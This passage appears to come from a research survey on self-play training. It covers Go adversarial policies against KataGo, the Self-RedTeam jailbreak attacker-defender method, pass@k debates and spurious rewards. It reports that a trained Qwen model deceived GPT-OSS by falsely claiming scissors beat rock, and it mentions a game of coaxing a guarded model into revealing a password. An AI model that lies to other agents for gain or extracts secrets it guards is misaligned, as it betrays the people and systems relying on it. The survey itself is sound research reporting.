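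Chance alone would produce cycles in about a quarter of triples if the versions were equally good or the judge chose at random. With 100 games per pair, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so version 1's 55% against version 4 could easily be luck, and only the first cycle would be convincing. Playing 400 games per pair would reduce the error to 2.5 points, but a test of eight checkpoints has 28 pairs and would need 11,200 games. The checkpoints should cover the whole run, since neighbouring versions may be too similar to reveal a cycle that develops slowly.

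The equilibrium of the table shows how much the old versions still matter. In the example, the equilibrium mixture is 61% version 4, 24% version 1 and 15% version 2, with no version 3. If version 4 beat all the others, it would get 100%. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for AlphaStar's league and found most of the weight on recent players. One player entered the mixture when it was created on day 20 and dropped out five days later, once newer players had completely overtaken it. The researchers concluded that there had been little forgetting or cycling.

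For a proposer and solver, the equivalent is a grid in which every saved solver attempts problems from every saved proposer. A newer solver that fails on old problems has forgotten something. Liu and colleagues ran part of this test in SPICE, using one early version of each role.

If newer versions lose to older ones, a developer can start by using past copies as opponents in a fifth to half of training games, as in OpenAI Five and the StarCraft experiment. This takes far less compute than a league. A table without cycles is less conclusive, because it includes only strategies that training has already produced.

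## Searching for weaknesses that self-play leaves

A developer can find weaknesses that a round-robin between checkpoints would miss by stopping a program's training and then training a new opponent solely to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned through self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it loses to amateurs.

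### Training an attacker against KataGo

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It started as a random network and played all its training games against fixed copies of KataGo. The first copies were older versions, because the attacker would have learned little from losing to the strongest one, and the researchers moved to stronger versions as its win rate rose. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because its task was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. In self-play, a program searches ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The attacker instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

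The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. With its search turned off, KataGo often passed because its evaluation wrongly put it far ahead, and it lost 99.9% of the games. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost every game.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched version of KataGo and got a second attacker with a completely different strategy. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this attacker while using 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the second attacker took more compute than training the first, at 14% of the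 compute used to train KataGo.

This attacker played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked as a novice. So amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This cycle includes one of the strongest Go programs, although under the spinning-top theory such cycles should become rare near the top of the skill range.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker places a few stones that look lost and lures KataGo into surrounding them, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have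 saved the ring as late as move 189, with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

The ring shape itself seems to cause the mistake. When the researchers recoloured one or two stones to break a ring, without changing who was ahead or which moves were best, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. More search helps, but in five lost games KataGo still chose a losing move at the decisive point even with 1 billion simulations.

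KataGo's creator, David Wu, thinks the network learned a way of judging groups from local patterns that doesn't work for large rings. Ordinary self-play is unlikely to correct this because rings are rare in normal games and both copies of the network misjudge them in the same way. When the network rates a ring as safe, its search seldom tries the moves that would prove otherwise. This explanation is plausible, but the attack alone doesn't prove it.

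Other programs make the same mistake. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on a Go server. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since beaten several top programs in the same way.

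### Defences that stop only known attacks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions containing rings. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained this version through its own self-play to roughly the level of top human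 players.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
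| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing.

The first two defences worked well against attackers that KataGo had trained on. But slightly different rings defeated KataGo again, even though people find them no harder to handle. The defences did make attacks more difficult, as the 4% in the table shows. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, but finding them takes a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training KataGo.

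Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause because the transformer was vulnerable too. A newer defence complicates that conclusion. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers. The original attacker, playing from 24 positions that already contained rings, beat a purely convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the combined network in 23.9%. They did not train a new attacker, so the combined network may be just as vulnerable to new variants of the attack as the earlier defences were.

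Both of these networks learned from a million human games, not from self-play, so self-play can't be the only cause of the mistake. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples could explain the error under both kinds of training.

### Running the test

The Go experiments suggest a procedure that would work for other self-play systems:

1. Freeze the trained model, and fix how much search or reasoning it may use.
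2. Train a new opponent solely to beat it.
3. Measure the model's losses over many games, with the players swapping roles.
4. Have the new opponent play ordinary players as well. If it beats them too, it may simply be a stronger player.

An attacker's results give a lower bound on the model's exploitability, because a better attacker might win more. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, equilibrium play averages 0. An attacker that won 97.3% of its games against KataGo averaged 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability was at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1.

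A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Three attackers in the nine-round experiment each did poorly against the version of KataGo they had trained to beat. But the last attacker beat all three versions, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. Developers should therefore train several attackers from different starting points.

The test can also track a model during training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. Opponents won about 1 point a round when they trained against a frozen early version of Solly, saved after 10,000 training steps. They won less against later versions, so self-play was removing weaknesses that these opponents could find.

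Results against a program's own copies can't replace this test. Two identical copies split their games evenly, however many weaknesses they share, and perhaps no past copy plays the strategy that would exploit those weaknesses.

Suppose a program always loses from a kind of position that comes up in one of every 10,000 self-play games. Fixing this weakness would hardly change its self-play results, so the training signal for fixing it is weak. But an opponent that can steer 90% of games into that position will win at least 90% of the time. The exploiters in AlphaStar's league were meant to find such weaknesses during training.

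### A frozen-target test with language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues ran a similar test in a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025). In each round, two players divide some coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more coins than there are, they get coins in proportion to their requests. Both do best over time by being honest and giving the coins to whoever values them more.

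The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes wrote that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this. A single run against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Neither target had trained on this game through self-play in the experiment, so these weaknesses are not evidence against self-play.

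Other agents in the study did learn through self-play. With ordinary reinforcement learning, both copies became greedy and earned 27.5 points a round each, although cooperation could earn them about 50. The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, which changes the training signal so that an agent learns to help its partner after good rounds and hold back after bad ones. The agents also trained against some past copies of themselves. When the researchers froze these agents and trained new opponents against them, the opponents could not exploit the agents and learned to cooperate instead.

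So at least one kind of self-play produced language models that passed a frozen-target test. The past copies alone don't explain this, because agents trained with them but without the changed signal still became greedy. The method is also unreliable, since two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. Because the game isn't zero-sum, the test also gives no lower bound on exploitability in the sense used for Go.

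### Self-RedTeam: one model as attacker and defender

Developers of language models also worry about requests designed to get harmful answers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model learns both to write such requests, as the attacker, and to respond to them safely, as the defender. A separate model judges the results. The attacker also gets a reward if the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

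A theorem in the paper covers a simplified version of this game, where a refusal always scores 0 and a harmful answer scores less. If the defender's answer to some request scored below 0, the attacker could gain by always sending that request and the defender could gain by refusing it, so the two would not be at equilibrium. At equilibrium, every answer is therefore safe, at least according to the judge. The guarantee doesn't apply if training stops short of equilibrium, and the rewards used in practice include terms that the theorem leaves out.

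Liu and colleagues tested the finished models with three automated methods that adapt their attacks to the model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Model | Attack over several messages | Single message, repeatedly refined | Single message, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
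| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Every attack's success rate fell, but attacks over several messages still succeeded most of the time. The judges that scored these tests weren't used in training, so the gains don't come only from exploiting the training judge. The attack methods search for weaknesses in a fixed model, as the Go attackers did, but they don't train an attacker specifically to beat it.

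The researchers also compared self-play with training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 74% of the time before training, 51% after defender-only training and 37% after self-play. The two methods did about equally well on some other benchmarks.

The experiment also showed a limit of frozen-target tests. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play. Once an attacker finds a tactic that works reliably, training puts little pressure on it to try others, so testing with a single attacker can miss many of a model's weaknesses.

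### Hide-and-seek against unfamiliar opponents

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) studies how well language models understand their opponents by having them play a simple zero-sum game. In each of 50 rounds, two players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker wins a point from the hider if the choices match and loses one if they differ. As in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with equal probability for each option.

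In one exploratory run, Qwen2.5-7B learned from example moves and then trained by playing against a frozen copy of itself. The table shows its average score over 20 matches in each role.

| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: repeat a winning choice, change a losing one | +26.9 | +27.2 |
| Program that models how its opponent learns | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −11.9 | −10.4 |

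The model was about even with the learning program but lost clearly to GPT-5.4, which won roughly 60% of the rounds. The model lost 11.9 points over those 50 rounds, or about 0.24 a round, whereas random choices would have lost nothing on average. GPT-5.4 had not trained to beat this model, and an opponent that had might have won more.

The study doesn't show that self-play caused the loss, because it has no matching run without self-play and training rewarded the model for predicting its opponent's moves as well as for choosing good ones. Another version, trained on stored games against scripted opponents, also lost to GPT-5.4, by 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider.

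In a further self-play run, the model playing seeker beat a copy of itself playing hider by an average of 17 points a match, up from 6.8 before self-play. With 50 rounds in a match, the hider's exploitability was at least 0.34 points a round. An average over both roles would have concealed this weakness, because the seeker's gains and the hider's losses cancel out. Reporting the two roles separately can reveal such a weakness before anyone trains an attacker.

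The study, which is mostly about prediction, suggests that language models may overlook weaknesses when they act as attackers. GPT-5.4 was much better at using information about an opponent than at working it out. It chose the best action in 67% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and in 96% when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true expectation.

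### What would link a weakness to self-play

Language models trained without self-play can be misled or manipulated, as the Qwen models were before Self-RedTeam training. To show that self-play causes a weakness, researchers would need to train two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute, one against its own copies and one without them, and then put equal effort into training attackers against each. The comparison between Self-RedTeam and defender-only training comes closest to this test, though it used benchmark requests instead of newly trained attackers. In that comparison, the self-play model was generally harder to exploit.

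## Judging whether training produced something new

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, so its skill at Go came from its training. A language model has already trained on text containing strategies, proofs and programs before self-play begins, so when its benchmark score rises afterward, it may have gained an ability or may just be using an old one more often. An ability can also be new to the model but familiar to people. AlphaGo Zero found some corner sequences that were new to human players as well.

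### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually test for new ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time before training and 50% of the time afterwards. Before training, it would have a 73% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. The improvement is useful, since people normally ask a question once, but the model could already solve the problem.

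| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 99% |
| 50% | 99.6% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The calculation has to be done problem by problem, because a model could also average 2% on a benchmark by always solving two problems in 100 and never solving the rest. Its pass@64 would then be 2% as well, and a rise to 50% would be strong evidence of new ability.

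Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers to problems in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the correct answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. The result also depends on k. With enough attempts, random typing would produce any proof, and AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could have played any of its later games. A claim of new ability therefore means that the old model couldn't solve the problem within a stated number of attempts.

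### Evidence that training mostly sharpens old abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with a verifier. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming and visual problems. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

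Guessing doesn't explain the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Programs that pass a full set of tests are also very unlikely to be guesses. The researchers also found that the base model already assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked only two problems.

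Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, raised scores at every number of attempts. In some self-play systems, such as GameSmith, most of the gain came from imitation. Any abilities the student model gained at that stage may have been new to it, but they didn't come from self-play.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the versions they had started from. Each model made eight attempts at every physics and mathematics problem. Yang divided the change in score into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and always got wrong. After subtracting problems lost in the same way, the third part added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

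With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Yang also selected problems where the trained models had done better at the 4,000-token limit. The trained models scored 68% on these and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five still looked like real gains after more sampling and a reading of the answers. However, all the starting models had already learned long reasoning from stronger models, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

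### Evidence that training can extend them

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further practice on that problem can barely raise the figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that rare solutions to other problems disappear. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes over the training data raised pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

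During training, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Luck could explain some of these changes, since a model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time will fail it 256 times in a row 28% of the time. Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, making the sampled wrong answers less likely, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30, and the gains on three other benchmarks were at most 0.4 percentage points.

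The best-known claim that training extended a model's abilities comes from ProRL, a 2025 project that trained models for much longer than usual. *AuXSpec* (2026) cites ProRL's finding that long training helped most where the starting model was weak. Yang, whose comparison included a successor, ProRL v2, attributed all of its physics gain to finishing within the token limit. If problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens also counted as unsolved, ProRL v2 would have extended that model's reach by 6.7 points. The support ProRL v2 gives the claim therefore depends on how unfinished answers are treated.

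*AuXSpec* reports stronger evidence from a less familiar task, turning descriptions of programs into specifications that a computer can check. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the model solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. The trained model solved more problems in eight attempts each than the starting model did in 256. The starting model's score was still rising, by 2.7 points with the last doubling of attempts, so more attempts would close some of the gap.

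*KARL* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that search for information, which did better with two attempts after training than with sixteen before it. But sixteen attempts are too few to rule out sharpening, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds to match the trained ones.

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model almost never wrote a program that passed every test in one family of tasks, so it learned nothing when rewarded only for complete success. The researchers first rewarded the share of tests passed, then switched to rewarding complete success. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 more steps, then suddenly found the key strategy.

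A large rise from a low starting point does not always show that training produced something new. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a rise from about 0.5% to nearly 50% on a quotation task to challenge the view that training only selects existing behaviour. But with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, the untrained model would already succeed at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time.

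### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement seems to come largely from the choice of tasks. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Most self-play studies measure success on school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily. A proposer can help with the second condition by adjusting the difficulty of the problems, but it cannot help with the first if it writes only what the model already knows.

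The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it did no more than sharpen a model that had already been trained to imitate solutions to the same questions, but it also raised pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint.

Averages can also hide gains that forgetting cancels out. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that practice on hard problems could help a model solve problems it previously couldn't, but make it worse at easy ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems the base model could solve but the trained model can't. A self-play study could report both gains and losses, as *AuXSpec* did.

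Outside help can enable a model to solve more problems, even in mathematics. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models from three families. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. When the models imitated a teacher's solutions to 20 hard problems before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models'. The teacher's solutions gave training something to reinforce on problems where the models' own attempts had all failed.

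For mathematics and standard programming problems, the evidence favours the view that training sharpens abilities the model already had. The case that training adds new abilities is stronger for less familiar tasks, but it rests on fewer studies.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information. The table shows how much its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from the initial 49.4%.

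| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A match with a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of this gain must have come from something the model could already do. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than the others. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

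The training procedure limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, which may explain how coin tosses strengthened this habit. With a limit of 20%, a token with a 10% chance can rise only to 12%, while a token with a 90% chance can never reach its limit of 108%. The limit therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones. When Shao and colleagues removed it, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and whether a run got better or worse depended on the random seed.

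Memorised answers are another possible cause of the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve stored answers. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data was collected, the rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled, partly because another study found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

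In Shao and colleagues' tests, Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from uninformative rewards, or got worse. This is a problem for self-play research because so much of it uses Qwen. Unlike the mathematics version, the general model Qwen2.5-7B, one of Absolute Zero's starting points, was less accurate when it wrote code (39.9%) than when it didn't (61.5%). When Shao and colleagues' training improved this model, about 94% of the gain came from problems on which it stopped writing code. Absolute Zero's gain in mathematics could partly come from a similar change of habit.

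### The comparisons a self-play claim needs

To show that self-play itself produced a gain, researchers need to rule out simpler explanations.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Training on human-prepared problems with the same compute | Any further training would have helped as much |
| Imitating the answers or games that self-play produced | The material taught the model, and competition added nothing |
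| Training with random rewards | Training brought out an existing habit |
| Repeating the experiment on other model families | The gain depends on one family's pretraining |
| Repeating each training run | The gain was luck |

A comparison at equal compute should include the compute used to write problems, check them and measure their difficulty. Self-play SWE-RL comes close to a fair comparison of training problems, because its baseline trained on human-prepared problems from the same software projects. Absolute Zero's baseline for the general Qwen model came from another team's training run, so the two runs differed in more than their problems.

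To compare self-play with imitation, researchers should train the imitation model on winning games or correct answers from the self-play run. SPIRAL trained its imitation model on a larger model's games, so its comparison changed both the training method and the source of the games.

For the random-reward test, a developer could keep SPIRAL's games but decide each winner by coin toss, or keep Absolute Zero's puzzles but reward answers at random instead of checking them with Python. Any remaining gain would not depend on winning or being right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used this test to measure dormant ability in checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. Early checkpoints barely improved with any reward, while some later ones reached high accuracy even with random rewards.

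The score before training also has to be measured carefully. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat showing the untrained model a few examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, so a poorly chosen prompt can make the gain from training look much larger than it is.

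Testing a second model family can change the conclusion, as Absolute Zero's much smaller gain with Llama shows. Repeated runs matter most when the gain is small. If scores from runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a 2-point lead would be inconclusive.

### What training changed in Absolute Zero

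In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) applied the pass@k test to self-play. They compared Absolute Zero's 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models with their base models on two programming benchmarks and AIME. Self-play helped when k was small, but the base models did better when k was large, as in Yue and colleagues' study of ordinary reinforcement learning.

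The drop at large k was not statistically significant, and Chae and colleagues suggest that self-play preserves a model's range better than ordinary reinforcement learning. But they didn't run the pass@k test on models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting points. The drop may also be real but too small to detect on a few benchmarks.

Chae and colleagues compared self-play, ordinary reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning by counting how many of a model's weights stayed exactly the same. Self-play left about 46% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights unchanged, which was less than reinforcement learning and more than supervised fine-tuning. They think self-play falls in between because the model both creates its training material and learns from it. But the models trained with the other two methods were public releases that differed in their data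 and other settings, and the number of changed weights doesn't show whether a model learned anything new.

Self-play also made the model's choices less varied, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Variety fell more slowly when the researchers stopped training the proposer. Rewarding the proposer most for problems solved half the time, as R-Zero does, lowered final accuracy by 2%. This is consistent with the small effect of difficulty rewards in Self-play SWE-RL.

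The paper also offers a proof that self-play can't escape the base model's limits. The argument explains why training rarely finds very unlikely solutions, but it doesn't show that self-play never can. In the strict version, training multiplies the probability of each sampled answer by some factor, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. But a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, so this version rules out almost nothing. A second version limits how fast the total probability of very unlikely answers can grow in one step. That growth can compound, though, so if the limit were a factor of 1.1 per step, 100 steps could multiply the probability by almost 14,000.

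### Strategies written as programs

Pass@k can show whether a solution is new to a model, but not whether people already knew it. That is easier to judge when a language model writes its strategies as programs, because people can read them. In the two studies below, self-play improved the programs while the language model's weights stayed the same.

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had GPT-4o write programs to play Car Tag, a chase game from 1951. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply, while the evader can turn at will. In the simplest version, GPT-4o received the current program for each side and the result of their contest, then tried to improve each program in turn. Another version kept a collection of programs and added a new one if it was different enough from the others. Otherwise, the new program replaced the most similar one if it played better.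 Each method produced 250 programs per side.

The programs used a wide range of techniques. Some pursuers predicted the evader's path with Kalman filters, which estimate motion from noisy measurements. Others searched possible future moves or evolved a plan by trial and error. Some evaders generated imaginary landmarks to hide beside or avoid. The best pursuers matched or beat those written by people, and the best evaders matched the best human-written one. However, the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

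Dharna and colleagues ran a control in which GPT-4o saw only an earlier program and wrote a new one without learning how any of them had performed. The control also produced strong pursuers, but its evaders were weak. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o already knew the techniques involved from textbooks and public code. Feedback made a much larger difference in a second game, where the aim was to get a guarded model to reveal a password. Competition can therefore help a model find strategies it would not write unprompted, but in Car Tag the model mostly drew on established methods.

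Hennes, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Code-Space Response Oracles*, 2026) used the PSRO method, but had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each best response as a program instead of training a network. One game was rock-paper-scissors played for 1,000 rounds, where a program can exploit patterns in its opponent's choices. They tested the resulting programs against 43 programs written for past competitions.

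The best program ran 32 predictors at once and weighted each one's vote by the fifth power of its score, so doubling a predictor's score gave it 32 times the influence. It also estimated the opponent's prediction of its move, and prepared a reply to the opponent's likely counter. It won by an average of 238 points per match, which would have placed it between second and third in the competition. The particular combination may be new, but the human-written winners had already succeeded with its main idea, which was to keep many predictors and use whichever worked best.

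When Gemini wrote programs without information about opponents, their average result was about the same, but their worst loss to any of the 43 opponents grew from 67 points to 614. Self-play helped protect the programs against particular opponents, even if the techniques came from pretraining.

The other game was a small version of poker played for 100 hands. The best program estimated how often its opponent folded and how likely its own cards were to win, then calculated whether a raise would be profitable. It bluffed constantly against a player who always folded and raised only with strong cards against one who always called. Poker players have long known both tactics. On average, the strongest version of the method won 110 chips from the player who always called, while a near-equilibrium player won 62.

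Hennes and colleagues accept that Gemini had probably read about such strategies, but argue that it still had to work out a new response to each mixture of opponents. That is true, but people also do this when they apply a known method to a new problem. Neither study identifies a strategy in these games that experts did not already know. Newly invented games, such as GameSmith's, would be a better test because there are no published strategies for the model to recall. Researchers could then compare the programs produced by self-play with those the same model writes without feedback and those written by people.
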